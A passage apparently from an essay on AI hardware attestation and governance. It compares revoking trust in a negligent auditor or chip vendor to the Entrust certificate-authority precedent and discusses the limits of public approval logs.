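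A bad auditor could be treated as Entrust was. Receivers' software would refuse any fingerprint the auditor approved after a certain date, while older approvals gradually expired and the auditor's clients found a replacement. The log's timestamps would prevent the auditor from backdating new approvals. If the auditor had knowingly passed unsafe systems, the older approvals would also have to be revoked, and the services they covered would stop working until someone else examined them.

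Dropping a chip vendor would be much harder than dropping a certificate authority. A website can replace its certificate in minutes, but an AI company that stopped trusting NVIDIA's attestations would have to find other GPUs, move its models to them and obtain new audits. A customer who insisted on this might have no service in the meantime. Receivers could more realistically refuse one generation of chips, or accept a vendor's machines only from operators they trusted. Even then, they would depend on the vendor to disclose a flaw or on outside researchers to find it, because a public log of approved software doesn't show that someone has stolen a chip's key.
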